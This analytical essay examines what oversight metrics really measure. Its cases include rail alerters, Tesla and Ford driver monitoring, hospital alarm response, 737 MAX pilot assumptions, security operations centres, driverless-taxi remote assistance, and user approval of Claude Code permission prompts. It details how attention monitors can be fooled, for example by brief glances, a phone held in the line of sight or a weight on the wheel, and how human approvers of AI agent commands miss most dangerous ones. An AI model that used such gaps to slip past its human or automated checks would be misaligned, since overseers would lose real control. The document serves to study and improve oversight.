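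Railways have long used a button press to check that a train driver is alert. An older device, the dead-man's pedal, brakes the train if the driver's foot comes off it, but an unconscious driver can hold it down. In 2003, a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall in New South Wales, and his train derailed on a curve at high speed. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal in position. An alerter, also called a vigilance device, requires the driver to keep acting. If the driver touches no control for a set time, it turns on a light and a buzzer, then applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button. US federal rules set the interval in seconds at roughly 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph that is 40 seconds, during which the train covers two-thirds of a mile.

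A driver who touched nothing else would press the button about 90 times an hour, always in response to the same light and sound. Such a repetitive action can easily become a reflex, and a drowsy driver might keep pressing the button while missing signals beside the track. The reset log would look the same if the driver were alert. The log is therefore good evidence that the driver has not collapsed, but much weaker evidence that the driver is watching the line.

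Tesla's hands-on check has also accepted button presses. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), using the turn signal, the cruise-control lever or any button on the steering wheel restarted the timer, just as moving the throttle resets an alerter.

### Wheel torque in two Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a lorry's trailer as the lorry turned across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During those 37 minutes, the steering wheel sensor detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds.

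The driver had nevertheless met the warning system's requirements. The car displayed its first warning, a message to hold the wheel, seven times. Six of those warnings were followed by a chime, but none by the second, louder chime. Above 45 mph, the software waited between one and five minutes before displaying the first message, so he could keep Autopilot running while the car detected his hands on the wheel about 1% of the time. He did not try to brake or steer before the impact.

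The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, though it could not establish what had distracted him. It called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, because driving is a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six manufacturers to find a better method.

The Williston data do not entirely discredit torque as a measure, however. Detecting torque for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes strongly suggests that something is wrong, but the software allowed intervals too long to make use of that signal. A European rule due to take effect in 2018 required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. If Tesla's long intervals had been the only problem, a shorter one might have solved it.

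The second crash makes that harder to believe. On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit ramp. The car hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Logs showed a strategy game open on his phone but could not show whether he was holding it.

In the final minute, the sensor registered torque 57% of the time, far more than at Williston, but the driver still didn't react. The car had given no hands-off warning for 15 minutes, because its software allowed three minutes without torque at that speed behind another vehicle. Tesla told investigators that the sensor sometimes fails to register a light touch, so his hands may have been on the wheel more than 57% of the time.

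Shorter intervals help only up to a point, because crashes develop quickly. At Mountain View, the car crashed less than six seconds after it turned to the left. The NTSB cites an analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, which found that most crashes leave a driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. Tesla later shortened its intervals, but at 90 mph the first alert still came after 10 seconds without torque, when the car had gone a quarter of a mile.

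The NTSB now called torque an "ineffective surrogate measure" and asked NHTSA to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them mandatory. By March 2026 NHTSA had done research but set no standard. Five of the six manufacturers had by then responded acceptably to the 2017 request.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways and monitors their gaze instead. Within nine days in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars in this mode ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Three people in the other vehicles died. In both cases, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash.

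The cars depended on their drivers to notice the danger, because they were poorly equipped to respond to it themselves. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore objects that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges would otherwise cause sudden braking. Ford also told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to react in such conditions.

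Ford's software defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. The car then gave an alert, and if the driver still did not look up, the alerts escalated until the car braked. But any look at the road that the camera registered, even one of 0.2 seconds, reset the timer. (After an alert for looking somewhere far from the road, such as the floor, the driver had to look at the road for longer.) A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and ahead for 0.2 would see the road 4% of the time and never get an alert.

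The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. A limit on single glances would not have caught him either, because each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices.

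The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Three seconds after the second alert, he was looking at the screen again. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total slightly understates his inattention, because most of the glance that set off the first alert must have come before the 30 seconds began.

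In the Philadelphia crash, by contrast, the monitoring camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her upright and facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone, so they tested how the software classified glances at one. In a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility, they reproduced her seating position with another driver, who held a phone above the wheel and looked in turn at the phone and at markers around the lower windscreen. A display showed the zone the software assigned to each glance.

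| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held sideways | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone, or the top of the wheel if there was none | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Lower part of the windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments | Instruments on one side, alternating between zones on the other | Instruments |

The software usually distinguished a gaze at the windscreen from a gaze just below it. Its mistake was to infer what the driver was looking at from gaze direction alone. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so its view does not include anything held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. If the driver holds a phone there in line with the road, the software cannot distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

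The test used one driver, three inches taller than the woman in the crash, in a stationary car. It shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, and the NTSB concludes nothing more from it. She was also impaired by alcohol, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and she was driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. Ford had designed the camera system to detect distraction, not impairment, which could have affected her driving even if her eyes had been on the road.

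The NTSB asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new vehicles so that it:

- warns about short distractions that add up over a longer period
- distinguishes real looks at the road from looks at objects, such as phones, in the same line of sight
- gives its first and later alerts through more than one sense, timed to keep the eyes off the road as briefly as possible

It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. It separately asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding.

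### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

In experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still drove into it. Even a camera that classified every glance correctly would not have flagged these drivers.

Researchers at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object.

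The 76 participants come from two of the three experiments, which *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail. As in the test-track study of early and late takeover requests, a hidden driver controlled the car, which followed a robot-driven vehicle at up to 70 km/h. All the participants had learned about the system's limits beforehand, with examples that included objects in the lane, and 60 of them learned this in classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder. Thirty of the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for five seconds.

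The obstacle, a balloon car in the stationary-car condition, first came into view about 11 seconds before the test car would reach it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to how soon they responded, and crash rates were similar with and without the rule. But with only 30 drivers in one group and 46 in the other, a 20-percentage-point difference in crash rates could have gone undetected. The result shows that keeping hands on the wheel is not a reliable safeguard, although the rule may still help some drivers.

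According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to handle it, so they didn't realise in time that they had to act. In interviews after the drive, 95% of these drivers said they had expected the automation to act, despite having been told otherwise. All of them had also reported high trust in its ability to handle the obstacle.

A weakness of both pieces of evidence is that the researchers questioned participants after the event. Someone who has just hit a balloon car may find it natural to say that their own car should have stopped. Participants on a closed track may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. If so, the 28% would overstate the danger on a public road.

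Pipkorn and colleagues report similar crash rates for the garbage bag and the car. Few people would choose to hit a car, so the crashes probably can't be explained by drivers judging the bag harmless and choosing to run over it. Drivers who crashed were also later than the others at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. This pattern fits the expectation account, but it would also fit drivers who were looking at the obstacle while thinking about something else.

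Gaze did give some warning of a crash. An earlier analysis of the half-hour before the obstacle, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, linked three patterns to crashing: looking too little at the path ahead, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. Low attention to the path was the most common, appearing in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Its usefulness as an alarm depends on how many of the drivers who didn't crash did the same. Because of the second pattern, a system that rewards time spent looking straight ahead would give a high score to some of the drivers most likely to crash.

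Victor and colleagues conclude that either the automation should not rely on the driver, or the driver must unmistakably understand that the automation needs an active person sharing control. One way to encourage this is cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without switching the automation off. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that this shared control keeps drivers more engaged but makes lane-keeping less exact. BlueCruise already allowed such corrections, but neither driver was using the feature as intended in the moments before the crashes.

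### The case for cameras

The best argument for gaze monitoring is that gaze is closer to the task than torque is. The NTSB accepts this argument and calls Ford's combination of gaze and torque an improvement on torque alone. It attributes the faults exposed by the two crashes to how Ford used the camera, and cites stricter requirements elsewhere as evidence that the technology can do better.

The most detailed of these come from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. A car needs eye-tracking to earn the programme's top rating, and the October 2025 protocol sets tests that the crashed Fords would have failed.

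| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected once they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

These rules close the loophole of the 0.2-second glance, but a driver could still look away for almost 10 seconds in total, broken up by brief glances at the road, then watch the road for two seconds and start again. This driver would spend roughly four-fifths of the time looking elsewhere without setting off either distraction warning.

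It is also uncertain whether the rules would have saved anyone in San Antonio. Under the three-second limit, the alert that came eight seconds before impact would have come at least two seconds earlier. The driver looked away for at least nine seconds between the start of that long glance and the crash, just short of the cumulative limit. Nobody knows where he looked during the three seconds between the alert and the start of the detailed gaze record. If he looked away for one more second then, he would have reached the limit, but two seconds of looking at the road would have reset the count.

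IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, published tests in March 2024 that check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-like object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight attached to the wheel can fool the hands-on check. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, also rates partial automation, and the NTSB notes that the two sometimes disagree about the same vehicle.

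These tests check whether a car detects certain behaviour and responds to it, not whether its alerts help drivers avoid a stopped vehicle. The Volvo experiments used a real obstacle, but every driver received reminders, so they cannot show how many more would have crashed without reminders. A NHTSA study cited in the 2020 NTSB report provides some evidence for an intermediate step, improved attention. It found that prompting drivers after two seconds of disengagement made them more attentive than prompting them after seven. Since July 2026 the EU has required gaze-based distraction warnings in all new cars, so how well these warnings prevent crashes now matters to a great many drivers.

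UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check whether the driver is available to answer a takeover request, rather than whether they are looking at the windscreen, because conditional automation allows the driver to look away. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must also have evidence of availability from at least two separate criteria within the last 30 seconds, such as use of the car's controls, blinking, eye closure or a deliberate movement of the head or body. Without this evidence, the car gives a warning at once, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

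Someone absorbed in a film blinks and shifts in the seat, and so counts as available. That suits the rule's purpose, which is to detect a driver who is asleep, incapacitated or missing. But the takeover experiments show that awake, seated drivers perform quite differently from one another when asked to take over, and the availability check does not predict which of them will look in the mirror before changing lanes.

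## Response times to alarms and calls for help

Many overseers do not watch a machine continuously. Nurses, security analysts and the remote staff who support driverless taxis do other work until an alarm or a request calls them, and their managers usually record how long they take to respond. "Response time" can refer to at least four intervals, all starting at the alarm:

- time to acknowledgement, when the person silences or accepts the alarm
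- time to first look, when they examine the patient, the instrument or the log
- time to correct diagnosis
- time to effective action

In an invented example, a low-oxygen alarm sounds for a child in hospital.

| Time after the alarm | What happens | Interval that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | The nurse silences the alarm from the corridor | Acknowledgement |
| 4 min | The nurse sees the child, thinks the finger sensor has slipped and refits it | First look |
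| 12 min | The alarm sounds again and the nurse silences it at once | |
| 15 min | The nurse finds that the oxygen tube has come off | Correct diagnosis |
| 16 min | The nurse reconnects the tube and the oxygen level recovers | Effective action |

The monitor's log would show two alarms, both acknowledged within 20 seconds. The child waited 16 minutes for oxygen.

### Bedside alarms and alarm fatigue

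An intensive-care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, classified nurses' responses to alarms as effective or ineffective. A response was effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. Silencing an alarm, delaying a response, ignoring the alarm, or switching it off without investigating counted as ineffective. Only 42% of responses were effective, with the share rising from 39% before the nurses had a manual on alarm management to 47% afterwards.

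Some of those ineffective responses would look excellent if judged by how quickly the nurse silenced the alarm. But the classification counts ignoring an alarm against nurses, even if the alarm needed no response.

Most alarms don't need a response. Researchers call an alarm actionable if it requires a clinician to do something. A nonactionable alarm can still be correct, as when a child's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers without help. The share of false alarms therefore understates how many alarms a nurse could safely leave unanswered. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 71% of alarms were valid and another in which 17% properly signalled a change in the patient or a problem with a machine.

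Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that comes from hearing too many alarms. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a small exploratory study of video from a children's hospital, found that nurses who had recently heard more nonactionable alarms from a patient were slower to answer that patient's later ones. The paper also cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly.

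A larger study from the same hospital filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. According to HealthDay, 11,745 alarms sounded, almost all of them valid, but only 50 were critical. Half of all alarms went unanswered for at least 10.4 minutes. These delays are less worrying than they look, because only about one alarm in 235 was critical. A nurse who spent two minutes on every alarm would spend nearly eight hours on visits for each critical one, and would have to neglect other patients to do it.

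A nurse should drop everything for an alarm when:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm needs action, H is the harm from waiting if it does, and C is the harm from abandoning the current task. For an average alarm in this study, H would have to be more than 235 times C to justify an immediate response, so a slow response can be sound triage. Doctors who override drug warnings that rarely matter face a similar choice.

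Nurses can use the type of alarm and the patient's recent history to estimate p for a particular alarm, and they seem to have done so. They answered the critical alarms in about a minute on average. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists circumstances linked to faster responses, including an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and having earlier answered an alarm that needed intervention.

Triage doesn't explain all the differences in response time, though. Nurses also slowed slightly with each hour of the shift, and alarms probably don't matter less later in a shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, so a ward that ranked its staff by response time would tend to put beginners at the top. The beginners may have been more alert, or worse at recognising which alarms could wait.

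The finding about recent nonactionable alarms is just as ambiguous. A nurse who has heard dozens of pointless alarms from one patient has good reason to expect another, but may also have stopped listening properly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by timing responses to actionable alarms separately. If nurses respond slowly only to nonactionable alarms, they are probably triaging well.

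*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that helps nurses check alarms. Worryingly, nurses answered actionable alarms more slowly than nonactionable ones. The median times were 8.1 and 3.6 minutes without the watch, and 3.3 and 1.6 minutes with it. Nonactionable alarms were far more common, so an overall average would mostly have reflected response times to alarms that needed no action.

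### The assumption of immediate action in the 737 MAX

When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it had to assume how pilots would respond if MCAS, part of the flight-control system, went wrong. MCAS was software that could push the aeroplane's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It did this when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, so a false reading from one sensor could trigger it.

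NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes Boeing's assumption that pilots in that case would readily recognise the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The procedure includes setting two cutout switches, which stop electric and autopilot trim commands from reaching the motor that moves the stabiliser. The assumption of immediate action came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and the NTSB's account doesn't specify how many seconds "immediate" meant. Relying partly on these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements.

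Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but in effect it tested only how they respond to one fairly clear symptom. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the column getting heavier. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two sides of the cockpit disagree about airspeed and altitude.

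The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had all of those warnings on 29 October 2018. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, they used the switches on their control wheels to bring it back up. This corrected the symptom, but MCAS could push again five seconds later for as long as the false reading lasted, and it did so more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered partly. The share of pushes they responded to would have been nearly perfect, even though the plane crashed and all 189 people on board died.

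The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, diagnosed the problem better. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the aeroplane was badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data from about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The crew had found the right procedure but never regained control, so their time to effective action has no end point.

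A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aeroplane, with the same fault, on the flight before it crashed. They noticed what was happening after several pushes, used the cutout switches and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. Competing alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to decide which procedure comes first. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and appropriately. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Its findings were preliminary, and it acknowledged that training, design and experience also affect how pilots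 respond, so the accidents can't show how much of the delay was due to the alerts alone.

### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Software raises alerts and analysts decide which of them are real. Managers often track two averages:

mean time to acknowledge = average of (t<sub>accepted</sub> − t<sub>alert</sub>)

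mean time to respond = average of (t<sub>resolved</sub> − t<sub>alert</sub>)

Definitions of response time vary between teams. *Mismatched SOCs* (Gwavava and Morin, 2025) uses mean time to remediation, which runs from when an analyst opens a ticket until it is closed. An alert could wait in a queue for a day before an analyst opens a ticket, and this measure would not include that day.

Neither average includes intrusions that set off no alert or alerts that nobody opens, and closing an alert without investigating it improves the average. A centre can therefore report response times of a few minutes while an intruder remains in the network for months. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM estimate that organisations take 241 days to identify and contain a breach, and points to the breach at the retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts.

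*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that would expose some of this: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. It describes overloaded analysts suppressing whole categories of alert or trusting the software's severity scores, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can use.

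Accuracy is a poor guide by itself because real attacks are rare. In one large centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An analyst there who dismissed every alert as harmless would miss every attack, yet would be right about 99.99% of the time and have a very short response time.

Better screening helps only so much when real attacks are rare, because most of the alerts passed on can still be harmless. Suppose a screener passes on 99% of real attacks and only 1% of harmless alerts. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, the screener would pass on about 101 alerts, about 100 of them harmless.

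In Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the usual measures make this worse, because analysts judged on how fast they close tickets will dismiss alerts as false positives when they should investigate. He would judge a security operations centre by whether it detects and responds to attacks in good time. If that time is measured from the attack, a missed intrusion is recorded as a long delay instead of being left out of the data. Real attacks seldom get far enough to provide many measurements, so he recommends using simulated attacks as well.

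Gwavava and Morin ranked the 11 student analysts at a university centre on time to remediation, tickets closed, severity of tickets and time spent on false positives. They then checked whether the rankings matched the manager's ratings on nine goals such as problem solving, curiosity and communication. The fastest analyst ranked eighth for tickets closed and ninth for severity, possibly because they chose easy tickets. The analyst who closed the most tickets, and the most severe ones, ranked eighth for speed.

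The manager's ratings were only weakly related to the overall ranking on the metrics. The analyst who ranked tenth on the metrics ranked second with the manager, and one who tied for second on the metrics ranked ninth with the manager. The published ranks give a correlation of about −0.5 between speed and the manager's rating, so faster analysts tended to get worse ratings, but with 11 analysts this could easily be chance.

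Gwavava and Morin's own table casts doubt on their conclusion that the metrics at least capture technical proficiency. The manager gave negative marks for technical proficiency to two of the five analysts who did best on the metrics, and positive marks to all four who did worst. But one manager's opinion isn't a criterion measure of oversight quality either, since most of the nine goals concern conduct and teamwork, and neither ranking shows which analysts would have caught an attack.

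### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi meets something it cannot interpret, it can ask a person in a distant office for advice. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long a vehicle waits before a human begins to deal with its request. Most of the figures he received measured only latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office.

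Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) collects the latency figures, some of which the companies supplied in later correspondence.

| Company | One-way network delay | Total time to a human answer |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not given |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US offices, 250 ms from abroad | "A matter of seconds" on average |
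| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not given |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye. The comparison is fair for the connection, but a full answer from the agent takes longer. If an answer takes five seconds in total, a round trip at 150 milliseconds each way accounts for 6% of that time, and the agent spends most of the rest reading, thinking and typing. Moving an agent from Manila to Michigan would save 0.2 seconds.

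Staffing probably affects the wait more than distance does. In its letter to Senator Markey (2026), Waymo said it had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Agents don't monitor the cars, and many vehicles may be parked or driving without difficulty, so the ratio is better than it sounds. We can't judge whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies declined to disclose. Waymo said the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The company's average answer time covers only requests that ended with advice, so it doesn't show how long the car would have waited in the other cases.

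The companies argue that delay matters little because the car keeps driving itself, or stops safely, while it waits. This argument is strongest when remote staff only advise the car. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

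A quick answer to a call for help can still do harm if it is wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

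The senator's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but latency seems unlikely. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, in one of the offices with the shorter typical delay, and the taxi was stopped in front of a bus whose signals were on. If the agent had taken another 20 seconds and answered correctly, the only consequence would have been a short wait.

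The incident also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would reject unsafe advice. Waymo says it measures its agents on correctness as well as handling time, which is the right pair of measures, but its letter gives no error rate.

### When response time is a good proxy

Response time is a good proxy when the alarm is reliable, the correct action is fixed and known in advance, and delay is the main cause of harm. An evacuation alarm in a plant that handles toxic gas can meet all three conditions. Workers don't have to diagnose the problem, they know the way out, and those who leave too late get hurt.

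These conditions work by removing the other terms in the chain of oversight. If T is the time from a genuine alarm to the completed action, and D is the time after which the action no longer prevents harm, then:

P(success) ≈ P(T ≤ D) × P(judge correctly) × P(action works)

When the alarm is reliable and the action is well rehearsed, the last two terms are close to 1, leaving only the probability of finishing before the deadline, which a stopwatch can measure.

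Even then, the average can hide the slowest responses, as it does with takeover times. Suppose patients with a certain heart rhythm need treatment within three minutes. One ward treats all ten of its patients in 90 seconds. Another treats nine in 30 seconds and the tenth in eight minutes, for a mean of 75 seconds. The second ward has the better average, but only it treated a patient too late, so the share of responses within the deadline is a better measure than the mean.

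An alarm for a lethal heart rhythm comes close to meeting the conditions, provided the ward has checked that those alarms are usually genuine. Most bedside alarms are too unreliable to qualify. The 737 MAX crews had very little time, but competing alerts made it hard to tell which procedure to use. Antibiotics for a suspected infection are a harder case, because delay can kill but a doctor first has to decide who is infected. The taxi in Austin most clearly fails the condition about delay, because it had already stopped and could safely have waited for the right answer.

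## Approval rates, override rates and review time

Some automated systems need a person's approval before they can act. A programming agent may need the user's permission to delete a folder, and an insurer's software may need a doctor's signature to refuse a claim. The log records each verdict and its time, so an organisation can easily calculate what share of proposals its reviewers approve, what share they override and how long they take. But the log doesn't record how many proposals deserved rejection, so the organisation can't tell whether a high approval rate comes from careless reviewers or good proposals.

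### What an approval rate can reveal

If a share π of proposals is dangerous, and a reviewer has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, then:

approval rate = 1 − πh − (1 − π)f

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and four invented reviewers each see a million proposals.

| Reviewer | Dangerous proposals rejected (of 1,000) | Safe proposals rejected (of 999,000) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
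| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 99.900% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers | 136 | 0 | 99.986% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100.000% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, with some false alarms | 136 | 864 | 99.900% |

The first two approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the second reviewer approves 864 dangerous proposals and the first approves none. The fourth reviewer is as bad as the second at catching dangerous proposals, but also needlessly rejects about one in 1,156 safe ones, which brings the approval rate to exactly that of the perfect reviewer.

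Short records are even less useful. In a run of 1,000 proposals, there is a 37% chance that none is dangerous, in which case the perfect reviewer also approves them all.

The approval rate tells us more when faults are common. A reviewer can't catch more faults than the number of proposals they reject, so:

h ≤ (1 − approval rate) / π

If an audit finds that one proposal in five is faulty, a reviewer who approves 99% of proposals catches at most 5% of the faulty ones. Showing this serious failure takes only the approval log and an estimate of π, the share of proposals that are faulty. But if one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, a 97% approval rate puts no limit on the hit rate, because the reviewer rejects 30 times as many proposals as there are dangerous ones and could be catching all of them.

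### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it shows a prompt for the user to approve or refuse before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks this high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex.

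They may well be, but the 97% approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who refused 3% would be refusing 30 commands for every dangerous one. They must then have refused most of those commands for some other reason, such as not wanting a command that was harmless.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain the 97%. But a plan gives the user much more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan may just mean that the user wants a different approach. The contrast would be stronger evidence of careless clicking if plans and commands were equally likely to have problems.

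The 97% also covers only the prompts that users see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For most of these users, the rule allowed any command, either explicitly or in effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. It is hard to say whether leaving out these decisions raises or lowers the rate. People who pre-approve routine commands see a higher proportion of unusual ones and might refuse more of them, while some of the least cautious users see no prompts at all.

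Anthropic then tested reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that blocks actions it flags as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment.

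The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives figures for where the two disagreed, so the full comparison can be calculated.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the automated check also blocked, but only six of the commands it allowed, or about 5% (top row, second column). The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a human reviewer added even less than the overall 13.6% would suggest.

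The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check showed no such decline. This pattern is known as approval fatigue, in which reviewers approve requests more readily after a long run of harmless ones. Some of this may be sensible triage, as with the nurses' slow responses to bedside alarms, but a user has to read a command to find out that it is dangerous.

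The decline may have another explanation. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the planted command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approved quickly from the start.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew that someone was watching, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so users might do worse against a subtle threat in real work. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

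Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether about one tester in seven would catch every such command and the rest none, or whether every tester had a one-in-seven chance. The difference matters to a company choosing whom to trust with approvals. For the experiment, Anthropic reports only hit rates, not how many safe commands the testers or the automated check wrongly blocked, so the comparison can't establish how well either told dangerous commands from safe ones.

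Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published these figures on 7 August 2026 to explain why the automated check would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans a week later. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though a gap of nearly 800 commands is too large for modest bias to explain.

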